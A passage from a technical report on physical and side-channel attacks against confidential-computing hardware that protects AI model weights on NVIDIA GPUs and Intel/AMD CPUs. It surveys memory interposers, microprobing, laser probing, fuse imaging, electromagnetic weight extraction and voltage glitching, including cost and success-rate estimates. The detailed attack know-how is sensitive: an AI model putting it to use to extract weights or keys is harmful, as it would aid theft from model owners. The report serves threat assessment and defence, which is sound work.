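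That advice is sound for active attacks, because a tag can reveal that someone has moved or altered data. It doesn't help against WireTap or TEE.fail, in which the attacker alters nothing. A fifth-generation Xeon with its integrity mode turned on is still the kind of machine on which TEE.fail works.

An update cannot fix the encryption either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine of current CPUs through microcode, the low-level code that a vendor can replace after sale. The Battering RAM team confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot stop its attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way for organizations to vouch for their own machines, says it is not currently realistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. It notes that Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which resisted this class of attack.

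The researchers do not dispute that the vendors had excluded physical attacks, but they object to how people use the products. Many blockchain services let anyone join with a machine at any location if its attestation is valid, so they rely on the TEE to avoid having to trust the operator. One such service, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum transactions each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and profit from seeing trades early. Operators of such services had often argued that attacks like this need a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. TEE.fail shows that expensive equipment is unnecessary, but it only partly rebuts the claim about the laboratory, because the researchers controlled every aspect of the machines they attacked. Some services have since begun to check where a machine is or to accept only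 listed CPUs.

AI companies seem to share the confusion. Intel disclaims replay protection against physical attackers, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) confirms that GPU memory is unencrypted. Yet *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written by two employees of Confidential.ai, a company in this field, describes TDX as detecting replayed memory in hardware and the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and took the security guarantees as given, so their measurements are unaffected, but readers could easily be misled about which attacks a confidential server resists.

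### The PCIe link

The other connections on the board are better encrypted than the memory bus. An interposer between the CPU and the GPU records only ciphertext that never repeats, so the table method doesn't work there. This protection matters because attackers have reconstructed neural networks by eavesdropping on unencrypted memory and PCIe buses, according to research from 2020 and 2021 cited by Gu and colleagues.

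The CVM is the weak point because its software encrypts the traffic with session keys held in the memory that TEE.fail exposes. Asad and Grunseid confirmed that software still handles this encryption on a server with eight B200 GPUs, a Blackwell model. While moving 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the host, they counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption routine on the CPU.

Two standards would move the work into hardware. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) puts an AES-GCM engine at each end of the PCIe link, so the CPU and the GPU encrypt every packet themselves. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs which devices a CVM will trust. The CVM first authenticates the device and checks its configuration. The device then locks that configuration so the host cannot change it unnoticed. The CPU then allows the device to read and write the CVM's private memory without the bounce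 buffer.

The main reason to adopt them is speed. On a B300, another Blackwell GPU, Yin and Wang measured transfers to the GPU at 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 55 without it, using a single CUDA context (a program's working session on the GPU). A 59-gibibyte model took 287 seconds to load with the default software. They cut this to about 8 seconds by spreading the work over several contexts, but they regard a future trusted device path through TDISP as the real remedy.

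The change would move the link's keys from the CVM's memory into hardware on the two chips, removing them as a target for an attacker with an interposer. But the weights would still pass through that memory on their way to the GPU, and so would the private keys that the CVM uses to receive them.

In December 2025 PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification. Each lets someone with access to the link get the receiver to accept packets that are stale, out of order or matched to the wrong request. The flaws weaken integrity and freshness but do not directly reveal the encrypted data. Their severity scores are low, partly because the attacker needs physical or similarly deep access to the machine, which someone inside the data center may already have.

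### The links between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs at once, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, usually routed through NVSwitch chips. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, this traffic is plaintext. According to Yin and Wang, NVIDIA treats the links as private because one customer gets the whole group of GPUs, so no other customer shares the links.

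This keeps out other tenants but doesn't stop someone with physical access from probing the wires. Intercepting NVLink traffic is harder in practice than intercepting memory traffic, because there is no module slot for an interposer and each NVLink wire carries data many times faster than a DDR5 wire. None of the three attacks of 2025 involved NVLink.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured the price on four B200s by running the same transfers with confidential mode on and off.

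| Measurement | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|
| Bulk copies between GPUs | About 11% of bandwidth |
| Copies made by the GPUs' compute units | About 18% of bandwidth |
| Operations that combine data from all GPUs | About 10% by their estimate; 13% to 16% from the bandwidths they list |
| Delay of a small write to another GPU | About four times as long |

The effect on a whole workload is smaller when the GPUs spend most of their time computing. With well-configured software, confidential mode slowed running a large model by 1.5% on four GPUs and by about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%, which the two researchers attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang report losses of 13% to 27% for several models on a B300 with default settings, but these come from the link to the CPU, and changing the scheduling recovers much of them. The slowdown from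 encrypting the links is therefore acceptable for a company that serves a model to users, but noticeable for one that trains it.

Blackwell can divide a group of eight GPUs among several customers, each with a partition of one, two, four or eight. The host runs Fabric Manager, the software that sets up these partitions. According to Yin and Wang, a customer can verify the GPUs and the CVM but not Fabric Manager or the switches' routing tables. A dishonest operator could therefore misdirect traffic on the shared links, but would gain little beyond ciphertext if only the customer's GPUs hold the keys. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode disables multicast, a feature in which the switch copies data to many GPUs. This is consistent with the switch being unable to read the data it carries, but does not prove it.

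Rubin's rack-wide bus encryption would close the NVLink gap across many more GPUs than one Hopper server contains. NVIDIA also designs the rack's Vera CPUs, so it, rather than Intel or AMD, is responsible for protecting host memory. Even with the links between chips encrypted, the rack's resistance to an attack like TEE.fail depends on whether the Vera CPU's memory encryption is deterministic.

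## Probing inside the GPU package and its memory

The wires between a GPU and its HBM run inside the package, with no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. In an H100, the GPU die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a slab of silicon that carries only wiring. Manufacturers also call this slab an interposer, but it is a normal part of the product. Below it is the substrate, a small circuit board whose solder balls connect the package to the card. In Blackwell, small silicon bridges set into an organic layer do the job of the single slab.

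Each HBM stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die, with copper-filled holes running vertically through the dies. A signal leaves the GPU through a microbump (a tiny solder joint), travels a few millimeters through the silicon slab, and enters the stack through another. In early generations of HBM, the microbumps are about 55 micrometers apart, less than the width of a typical hair. The contacts on a DDR5 module are 850 micrometers apart.

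HBM is fast mainly because it has many wires, which also makes it hard to tap. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires, excluding those for error correction.

| GPU | Memory | Stacks | Data wires per stack | Data wires in total | Average speed per wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | HBM2E | 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 3.2 Gb/s |
| H100 (SXM) | HBM3 | 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 5.2 Gb/s |
| B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 7.8 Gb/s |
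| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 9.4 to 10.7 Gb/s |

The speeds are total bandwidth divided by the number of data wires. Rubin's speed is a range because NVIDIA's technical blog gives a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and its product page gives 19.2.

### What an attacker would have to open

The back of the GPU die faces upward, against the cooler, so an attacker has to remove the cooler before reaching it with a probe. If the aim is to read the weights of a running model, the GPU has to stay on. NVIDIA ran the B300 with a power limit of 1,100 watts in its own benchmarks, so the attacker would need another way to cool the GPU that leaves room for a probe.

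The memory wires are still out of reach because they run underneath the dies and through the narrow gap between them. An attacker could dig down through the filling in that gap, or up from below through the substrate and the silicon interposer. An attacker could also lift off a memory stack, put a circuit under it and rejoin thousands of microbumps, but lifting the stack would cut its power and lose its contents.

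The attacker could in principle record one wire, move the needle to the next and combine the recordings later, because the weights don't change and a GPU running a conventional language model reads nearly all of them for every token it generates. An H100 can read its whole 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, but if each move took ten minutes, covering 5,120 wires would take five weeks of uninterrupted work without a mistake. The needle would also disturb the signal, since the GPU's drivers are designed for a very short wire and little additional load. There appears to be no published case of anyone reading even one HBM wire in a working data-center GPU.

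Much of the literature treats this difficulty as settled. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a database accelerator that relies on HBM to hide both the data and the addresses a program uses. It calls snooping on HBM extremely difficult, citing a 2018 paper. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the geometry of the package rather than on experiments.

Even if nobody opens the package, a GPU's isolated memory can leak indirectly through the host CPU, which manages the GPU's memory and dispatches its work. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier work showed this, and they therefore moved those functions onto the accelerator.

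### Whether the memory is encrypted

Hopper leaves its HBM unencrypted because NVIDIA considers memory inside the package safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers.

The sources disagree about Blackwell. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100 adds encryption for both HBM and NVLink. They cite no source for the HBM claim, and they tested only an H100 because no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time.

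NVIDIA's own documents, however, suggest without confirming that the B200 does not encrypt its memory traffic. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for servers, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory". The B200 entry in the same document does not mention such encryption. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are soldered to the card around the GPU, where an attacker could reach the wires, whereas the B200 uses HBM, which sits inside the GPU package.

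The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, from the same month, describes encryption of the PCIe and NVLink connections on Blackwell but not of HBM. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it appears in a passage about what a malicious hypervisor can reach and could refer to data on its way to GPU memory, so it's too vague to support the claim about the B100.

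Performance measurements give a further hint about whether the B200 encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues expected HBM encryption to cause a noticeable slowdown, since memory encryption caused much of the overhead they measured on CPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing had almost no effect on computation inside the B200, and that total overhead was below 1% for well-configured software on one GPU. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so a slow encryption engine would probably have shown up in their results, though a fast one might not have.

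The B200 and B300 most likely leave their HBM unencrypted, as Hopper does, but none of these NVIDIA documents says so outright. Yin and Wang, who took their measurements on a B300, also describe GPU memory as unencrypted.

It is harder to tell whether Rubin encrypts its HBM. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports, as VentureBeat does, that the rack encrypts every bus. Taken literally, this would include the connection between a GPU and its HBM. In context, it more likely means the links between chips, which the rack-scale design adds. Until NVIDIA specifies which buses it means, a customer should assume that Rubin's HBM holds plaintext.

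### Needles and ion beams

Microprobing is the oldest way to read a live chip. An analyst removes the material covering a metal wire, lowers a fine needle onto the wire and records its voltage while the chip works. Many wires are too small or too deep for a needle, so analysts often prepare the spot with a focused ion beam, which can cut through material or, with the right gas, deposit metal. The beam can expose a buried wire and build a contact pad on it. It can also cut one connection and make another, a technique called circuit editing that chip designers use to test a correction before they pay for new silicon.

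Christopher Tarnovsky showed in 2010 that one person could use these tools to read the internal data of an Infineon security chip as it ran. The work took him about six months. The chip came from a family that was also used as the security module in PCs.

*Breaking and Entering through the Silicon* (Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues, 2013) describes two attacks through the back of a chip. Security chips often have a mesh of sensor wires over the front, but those on the market had nothing comparable at the back. The team first captured decrypted data directly from the data bus of the chip's processor, then edited the circuit to set the security fuses to any value they chose. The chip kept working in both cases. A new ion-beam system for such work costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, although, as the team pointed out, second-hand sales keep lowering the price, and laboratories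 rent out time on theirs.

Neither result carries over easily to an H100. The targets were small chips made with much older processes, with narrow internal buses that a few needles can cover. An H100 has 80 billion transistors in a 5-nanometer-class process, and an attacker would first have to find the right wire without NVIDIA's layout. The small security processors are easier to target than the compute units because they handle far less data, but their wires are just as fine.

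Circuit editing is probably the more serious threat of the two. Reading HBM means tapping thousands of wires, but a single control signal may determine whether a debugging port is open or the firewall is active. An attacker who changed that signal could have the GPU's own circuits deliver the data. Editing normally takes place in a vacuum chamber with the chip switched off, so it can't recover a model that is already loaded. But an attacker could edit a GPU before it enters the data center. The edited chip would still have its genuine identity key, and its attestation report would look normal unless one of the 64 measurements covered the altered signal. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a GPU.

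### Reading through the back of the die

Silicon is nearly transparent to infrared light, so a microscope can image the transistors through the back of the die. In optical probing, an attacker aims a laser at one spot, and the voltage on the transistor there changes the reflected light. Because the change is tiny, the instrument has to average over many repetitions of the same operation, so the attacker must be able to make the chip repeat it.

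In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) used this method on a Xilinx Kintex-7, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the customer configures after purchase). The chip loads its configuration from an encrypted file and decrypts it internally. The researchers read the decrypted data as it passed through the chip. The back of the die was already exposed, so they did not thin or polish the silicon. The chip survived. They estimated that finding the relevant circuits and carrying out the attack would take less than ten working days.

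A year later, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues (2018), in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, recovered a 256-bit key from a newer Xilinx chip made on a 20-nanometer process. A small battery keeps this key in memory while the rest of the chip is off. A laser gently heats one memory cell at a time, and the resulting change in the current drawn from the battery depends on the stored bit. The chip's defenses could not react because the rest of the chip was off. The attack took less than seven hours to develop.

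A laser microscope of this type costs roughly a million dollars. A state can afford one, and failure-analysis laboratories rent theirs out.

It is less clear how well the method would work on current GPUs. In their 2017 attack, Tajik and colleagues had a resolution of about one micrometer on a 28-nanometer chip. A standard memory cell on such a chip covers about 0.13 square micrometers, so the laser spot covered about six cells. In the 5-nanometer generation, a cell covers about 0.02 square micrometers, and the same spot would cover nearly forty. Better lenses make the spot smaller, and an attacker may not need to resolve single memory cells. The 2017 attack succeeded even though the spot was much larger than the transistors, and Tajik and colleagues used this result to dispute the common claim that small features protect a chip.

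Physical access is less of a barrier for optical probing than for the other methods. With the cooler off, the back of a data-center GPU is close to the surface, like that of the Kintex-7. The identity key is a more realistic target than the weights because an idle security processor gives off much less heat than a GPU running a model, and because the attacker can restart a purchased card and make it repeat its startup or attestation as often as the measurement requires. No one has publicly demonstrated optical probing on an H100 or anything comparable.

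### Imaging the fuses

If the attacker only wants a permanent key, the chip doesn't have to work afterwards. A fuse stores a bit as a physical change in the chip. In the older kind, programming destroys a thin conducting strip, and an electron microscope can show which strips are gone. Programming an antifuse instead creates a conducting path through a thin insulating layer. This path is much harder to see, so manufacturers often choose antifuses for keys.

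In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced the results of a public contest to extract a secret from the antifuses of its RP2350 microcontroller. The security company IOActive submitted one of the winning entries. Its team took the chip apart and scanned the memory with a focused ion beam, which charges the surface so that contacts with a path to ground look different from those without one. In its simplest form, the method reveals only the combined value of two neighboring cells, although IOActive said that more work could separate them. The company estimated that someone with the equipment could extract the contents within days. The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometer process. It costs about a dollar, so an attacker can destroy a few samples at little expense.

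Gu and colleagues report that only the SEC2 security processor can read the H100's fused identity key, but this restricts only other circuits on the chip and would not stop an attacker from examining the fuses under a microscope. NVIDIA's public descriptions do not establish which type of fuse holds the key, or whether the fuses hold the key itself or an encrypted copy. If the key is encrypted with a secret built into the chip's logic, an attacker has to recover that secret too, but would need to do so only once if all H100s share it.

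Fuse imaging seems closer than the other methods in this section to working against a GPU's identity key. It needs no live measurement or precise timing, and an attacker who fails loses only the chip. The main uncertainties are the GPU's much finer manufacturing process and the key's unknown format.

### Memory after the power goes off

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory refreshes it many times a second. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) found that without refreshing, memory modules at normal temperatures took from a few seconds to about half a minute to lose everything. When they cooled modules to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes. With equipment that cost almost nothing, they could move a cold module to another computer and search it for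 encryption keys without destroying the module.

An attacker can't move HBM to another device to read it, because the stack is soldered into the package and only the GPU die has a working connection to it. The attacker would have to restart the GPU and make it return the old contents. But secure boot accepts only NVIDIA's firmware, and the GPU overwrites its memory during a reset, before anyone else can use it. The attacker would have to stop the overwrite before the charge faded, for example with a voltage or laser fault. HBM also runs hot, which makes the charge leak faster.

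The attacker might instead try to keep the memory powered while the rest of the chip restarts. Mahmod and Hicks (2022), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, did this with the SRAM inside several Arm-based processors, including the one in the Raspberry Pi 4. These chips have separate power supplies for different parts, so the researchers could hold one supply on from outside while they cut the others. The memory kept its contents without error, and they didn't need to open or cool the chip. DRAM needs refreshing as well as power, but it usually has a self-refresh mode, so something similar may be possible with HBM. No one has published a cold boot attack on HBM or a version of the Raspberry Pi attack on a data-center GPU.

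### Power and electromagnetic emissions

A chip draws slightly more current when more of its bits change, and the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic field. An attacker can record either the current or the field from outside the package.

Recording the electromagnetic field can reveal a neural network's weights as well as keys. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with correlation analysis on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras.

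1. The attacker gives the network many inputs and records the field each time.
2. For one weight, the attacker lists the values it could have. For each candidate, they calculate the intermediate result that the GPU would get from each input, and from this how strong the signal should be.
3. They compare each list of predictions with the recordings. The correct candidate should match best, because only its predictions follow what the chip really did.
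4. They repeat this for the next weight, reusing the same recordings where they can.

The researchers recovered parameters of real convolutional networks, a type often used for images. This kind of work needs only a near-field probe and a fast oscilloscope, which together typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and it doesn't harm the device.

The Jetson Nano's GPU, made on a 20-nanometer process, has a single block of compute units. An H100 has 132 larger blocks working at the same time, and each adds to the noise around the one the attacker wants to measure. Model size is an even greater problem. At one second of analysis per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would take more than 2,200 years on one computer. The work is easy to divide among many computers, but the attacker still needs recordings in which every weight leaves a usable signal. Recovering a frontier model this way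 looks impractical at present. A small set of valuable parameters, such as the changes from a fine-tuning run, would be easier to recover.

Other information is easier to obtain. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022) placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor near a desktop GPU's power cable and worked out the structure of the network the GPU was running, though not its weights. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts fine-grained timers and profiling tools. These restrictions stop software from measuring the GPU but don't affect a sensor beside it.

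The one clear result on a server GPU is from 2015, when Luo, Fei and colleagues recovered an encryption key from the power consumption of an NVIDIA Tesla C2070 as it encrypted data (*Side-Channel Power Analysis of a GPU AES Implementation*). The C2070 is a 40-nanometer card that predates confidential computing by more than ten years, and the encryption software had no protection against this attack. The result shows that a server GPU's parallel design does not hide a key by itself. It provides little evidence about the H100's security processors, which are separate circuits and may have countermeasures.

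For those processors, a better comparison is the security chip in the YubiKey 5, a device for logging in to accounts. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time taken by one step of the chip's ECDSA signing varied slightly with a secret number. With equipment costing around 10,000 euros, a few minutes of electromagnetic recording were enough to recover the private key. The chip's maker, Infineon, specializes in resisting such attacks, yet the flaw had gone unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 security evaluations. A GPU also signs with elliptic-curve keys, and it will sign a report for anyone who sends it a random number, so the owner of a card can collect as many recordings as they like. This doesn't show that NVIDIA's code has a similar flaw, but a chip whose threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks has probably had less scrutiny of this kind.

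### What has been shown, and on which chips

| Method | Best public result | Chip | Rough cost of equipment | Chip survived | Shown on a data-center GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprobing | Decrypted data read from a processor's bus | Microcontroller, older process | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, or rental | Yes | No |
| Circuit editing | Security fuses set to chosen values | Microcontroller, older process | Same | Yes | No |
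| Optical probing | Decrypted configuration file | Xilinx Kintex-7, 28 nm | About $1 million, or rental | Yes | No |
| Thermal laser stimulation | 256-bit key | Xilinx UltraScale, 20 nm | Similar, or rental | Yes | No |
| Fuse imaging | Contents of antifuse memory | RP2350, 40 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, or rental | No | No |
| Cold boot | Encryption keys from DRAM modules | Memory modules in PCs | Very low | Yes | No |
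| Electromagnetic analysis | Neural-network weights | Jetson Nano, 20 nm | Tens of thousands of dollars | Yes | No |
| Power analysis | AES key | Tesla C2070, 40 nm | Tens of thousands of dollars | Yes | Yes, an older card without confidential mode |

The costs are typical instrument prices and exclude specialists' salaries, which may well be higher. The table covers only public work. Intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories have reasons not to publish, so an empty last column is weak evidence about what a state can do.

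### Why a destroyed GPU can still pay

An attacker trying to read weights from HBM loses those on a GPU if a mistake cuts its power or resets it. A large model is also spread across many GPUs. One with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least thirteen H100s, and the attacker would have to read all thirteen or find the missing parts in other copies of the model. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the chance of thirteen successes in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. A data center may run many copies, so the attacker could try again after a failure, but each dead GPU brings a technician to the rack and makes discovery more likely.

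The identity key stays useful after the chip is destroyed, so the attacker can buy GPUs openly or through a front company and work on them for months in a private laboratory. Only one attempt has to succeed. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so ruining twenty would cost about $600,000, less than a new laser microscope.

The attestation key would be almost as useful. An attacker who extracted it could sign false reports for the firmware version that the GPU was running, and verifiers would accept them until they required a newer version. The fused secret may also allow an attacker to calculate the attestation keys for later versions.

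To use a stolen key, the attacker must also control a server to which the owner will send the weights, and replace its real GPU with an imitation. The CVM and the CPU's report can be genuine, so this attack works even if Intel or AMD fixes the flaws that TEE.fail exploited. It fails if the owner accepts only GPUs whose identities were recorded before delivery, unless the attacker has extracted the key of one of those GPUs. In that case the destroyed chip would be missing from the data center, and the attacker would have to explain its absence or use an extraction method that leaves the chip working.

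## Fault injection against the security processor

An attacker may be able to get a GPU's secrets without opening the package, by disturbing the security processor at the right moment. A chip computes correctly only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. If the supply voltage drops for an instant, signals inside the chip travel more slowly, and some arrive too late for the next clock tick. The processor then stores a wrong value or skips an instruction. Usually it crashes, but sometimes it keeps running with the error.

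### How a fault defeats a check

The end of a secure boot check is only a few instructions long. The boot processor checks the firmware's signature, stores the result, and jumps to an error routine if the signature is invalid. If a fault makes the processor skip that jump, it continues to the next instruction, which starts the firmware, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or break any cryptography.

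Fault injection can also defeat the locks that protect boot code. Many chips let the processor read its boot code only during startup, and a single instruction then blocks access. If a fault makes the processor skip that instruction, software that runs later can read the boot code and any keys stored with it.

A fault can also reveal a key by corrupting a calculation. An RSA signer publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, many programs compute a signature separately for p and for q and combine the two results. Let p be 5 and q be 11, so N is 55, and let the public exponent be 3. The correct signature on the message 2 is 18, because 18³ − 2 = 5,830, a multiple of 55. Suppose a fault changes only the result for 11, and the program returns 8. 8³ − 2 is 510, which is a multiple of 5 but not of 11. The greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is therefore 5, one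 of the secret primes. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but finding a common divisor is still quick.

### Ways to disturb a chip

| Method | Precision | Typical equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Good in time, but affects everything on the same supply | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Wires on the circuit board |
| Clock | Can affect a single tick, but reaches everything on the same clock | Tens to hundreds of dollars | The chip's clock input, or software that controls the clock |
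| Electromagnetic pulse | Good in time, and limited to one region of the die | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | A small coil close to the chip, normally with the cooler off |
| Laser | Good in time, and down to small groups of transistors | $100,000 or more | Exposed silicon, usually the back of the die |

The costs are rough market prices. Clock faults are the least promising on a modern server chip because it makes its own fast clock from a slower outside signal. However, *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that used software to overclock a Nexus 6 phone and extract secrets from its protected area. The paper also cites a case in which electromagnetic pulses bypassed secure boot on a Broadcom processor.

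Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues point out in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) that lasers and electromagnetic pulses can target one part of a chip but need more elaborate equipment than voltage glitching does. The best-documented attacks on processors like those in a data center used voltage glitching.

### AMD's secure processor

The closest precedent for an attack on a GPU's root of trust is an attack on the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm core inside AMD's server CPUs. It manages the keys that encrypt each CVM's memory and signs the attestation reports. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked one CPU from each of the three generations that then supported SEV, Zen 1 to Zen 3.

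When the machine starts, the secure processor loads a public key from a flash chip on the main board and compares the key's hash with a copy in its read-only memory. It then uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. The researchers replaced the key in the flash chip with their own, added firmware signed with it, and disturbed the voltage during the comparison. When this worked, the processor accepted their key and ran their firmware.

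The researchers could control the voltage from outside the chip because a separate regulator on the main board supplies it. The CPU sends commands to the regulator over a simple bus, and they soldered two wires to that bus to send their own. They needed a microcontroller board for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. The microcontroller board is small enough to leave inside a server.

On a Zen 2 machine, researchers changed the firmware that enforces a customer's ban on debugging, which let the host request the CVM's memory in decrypted form. Attestation would still have succeeded, because changing this firmware does not change the CVM's measurement.

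The researchers also extracted the secrets behind the attestation keys. AMD had designed these keys so that a firmware update would make a stolen one useless. The secure processor starts from a fused secret and, for firmware version v, applies the hash function SHA-384 to it 255 − v times. Someone with the result for version 10 can hash it to get the result for version 9, but cannot reverse the hash to get version 11. (The real scheme repeats this for several pieces of firmware.) But the version number comes from the firmware itself. The researchers set theirs to 255, so the boot code gave their firmware secrets from the top of the hash chain, and they could calculate the Zen 3 CPU's attestation keys for every version.

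No firmware update can repair a CPU whose secrets have leaked in this way. To prove the leak, the team published signatures over the title of their paper, which anyone can verify with public keys from AMD's servers. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement on the attack. Zen 3 also encrypts its firmware, but the researchers used the compromised security processor to decrypt the key protecting it.

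An attacker can extract these secrets from a purchased CPU, as with Intel's provisioning key. On Zen 3, this no longer requires soldering, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* has since presented a software-only attack. Buhren and colleagues' paper does not cover Zen 4 or Zen 5, which newer GPU servers use.

### Intel's enclaves

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of board against Intel's SGX a year earlier, but disturbed a running enclave instead of the root of trust. Researchers had already shown that malicious software could cause errors inside an enclave by lowering the CPU's voltage. Intel responded by letting manufacturers disable the software voltage control and by including the control's status in SGX attestation. VoltPillager, a device costing about $30, bypasses this defense by sending commands directly to the voltage regulator.

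The team recovered an RSA key from an enclave by the method in the example above. They also used a correct and a faulty ciphertext of a message to recover an AES key from an unmodified sample enclave that Microsoft supplies to developers. Getting a fault took less than 15 seconds, and calculating the key took about two minutes on a 16-core computer.

Some faults delayed a write to memory, so the next instruction read the old value. The researchers also produced this effect on a laptop by lowering its voltage through software instead, and used it to make an enclave write past the end of an array even though the enclave's code checked the limit correctly.

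The team used VoltPillager only on Core i3 processors, which are for desktops and small PCs, so the results don't show that it works on a Xeon. The attacker also has to keep the machine from crashing, because the enclave's secrets are lost in a crash. A crash matters much less in the AMD attack, because the attacker can restart the CPU and try again.

Intel told the researchers in May 2020 that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model and that it would take no further action. It responded in much the same way to attacks using memory interposers five years later.

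### NVIDIA's Tegra chips

Attackers have used voltage faults to break the boot processors in NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which are used in consoles, cars and robots. After Nintendo released the Switch with a Tegra X1 in 2017, several groups used a fault to skip the instruction that locks the boot code, so they could read the code and look for bugs. Others used a fault to skip the signature check.

Bittner and colleagues asked whether the next chip, the Tegra X2, had the same weakness. They found that its boot code contains a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses before sale. The loader runs any program it receives over a serial connection without checking a signature, because NVIDIA relied on the fuses to keep it off. They turned the loader on by injecting a fault during the fuse check.

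The team had to remove components from the module and solder a transistor to it. Their first success came after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once they knew roughly which settings worked, they could succeed in less than ten seconds. They read out the protected boot code and its keys, and decrypted the next stage of the firmware. They also found evidence that the boot code holds keys that NVIDIA's customers use to protect their own secrets in the factory. Neither NVIDIA nor the customers can change those keys after production.

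NVIDIA reproduced the result and said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues found some independent support for this claim in leaked boot code for the X1+, a revised X1, where they saw such countermeasures. The X2 had none, although voltage faults had been well known in the smartcard industry since about 2000.

### Why low success rates matter little

Buhren and colleagues' attack on the Zen 3 CPU succeeded in only about 0.13% of attempts, even with their best settings. But each attempt took about three seconds, so a machine could make 1,100 an hour without supervision. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

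1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | After an hour (1,100 attempts) | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 76% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 23% | 84% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

A countermeasure that makes faults ten times less likely to work therefore delays the attacker by hours or days, which matters little if the card is in a private laboratory. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice the successes came in clusters, and Buhren and colleagues warn against using their rates to predict the longest possible wait. The average wait they measured ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

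A lockout counter limits the number of attempts on each chip. The chip records each failed start in permanent memory and, after a set number, refuses to start again or destroys its keys. With a limit of ten and a success rate of 0.13% per attempt, the attacker's chance on one chip is 1.3%. An attacker can still buy more chips. A hundred H100s at $30,000 each would allow 1,000 attempts and a 73% chance of at least one success, for $3 million.

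That estimate is too favorable to the attacker because it assumes they already know the best settings. Finding them took far more attempts. Buhren and colleagues needed up to six hours, or as many as 6,600 attempts, to get a first success on each CPU. At ten attempts per card, a search that long would ruin 660 H100s, worth about $20 million. A state could afford this, but buying and ruining so many cards would be harder to hide.

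Slowing the attacker down is much less effective than stopping them. If the chip only enforced a one-minute wait after each failure, the attacker in the Zen 3 example would still have an 85% chance of succeeding within a day.

Lockouts have their own problems. The chip must record each attempt before it makes the check, or the attacker can cut the power after a failed check and before the chip records it. A second fault might skip the instruction that updates the counter. The limit must also allow for ordinary crashes and power failures, because owners will not accept a GPU that permanently disables itself after a series of them. The AMD processor evidently had no effective limit, since the researchers made nearly 490,000 attempts on the Zen 3 CPU. It is unclear whether the H100 has one.

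### What this means for an H100

None of these studies reports a fault attack on an H100 or a later data-center GPU. That is weak evidence that the chips are secure, because the three papers on voltage faults all appeared before NVIDIA released the H100. The Tegra results don't apply directly to these chips, since NVIDIA had added countermeasures against fault injection to its data-center GPUs two generations before Hopper. These can include glitch detectors and redundant checks, but NVIDIA has not published how well its countermeasures work.

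An attacker would also have to take over the security processor before the owner sends the weights. Restarting a GPU erases its memory, so a fault during startup cannot recover a model that is already loaded. To keep attestation from exposing altered firmware, the attacker would also need control of the code that takes the measurements, or a copy of the attestation key.

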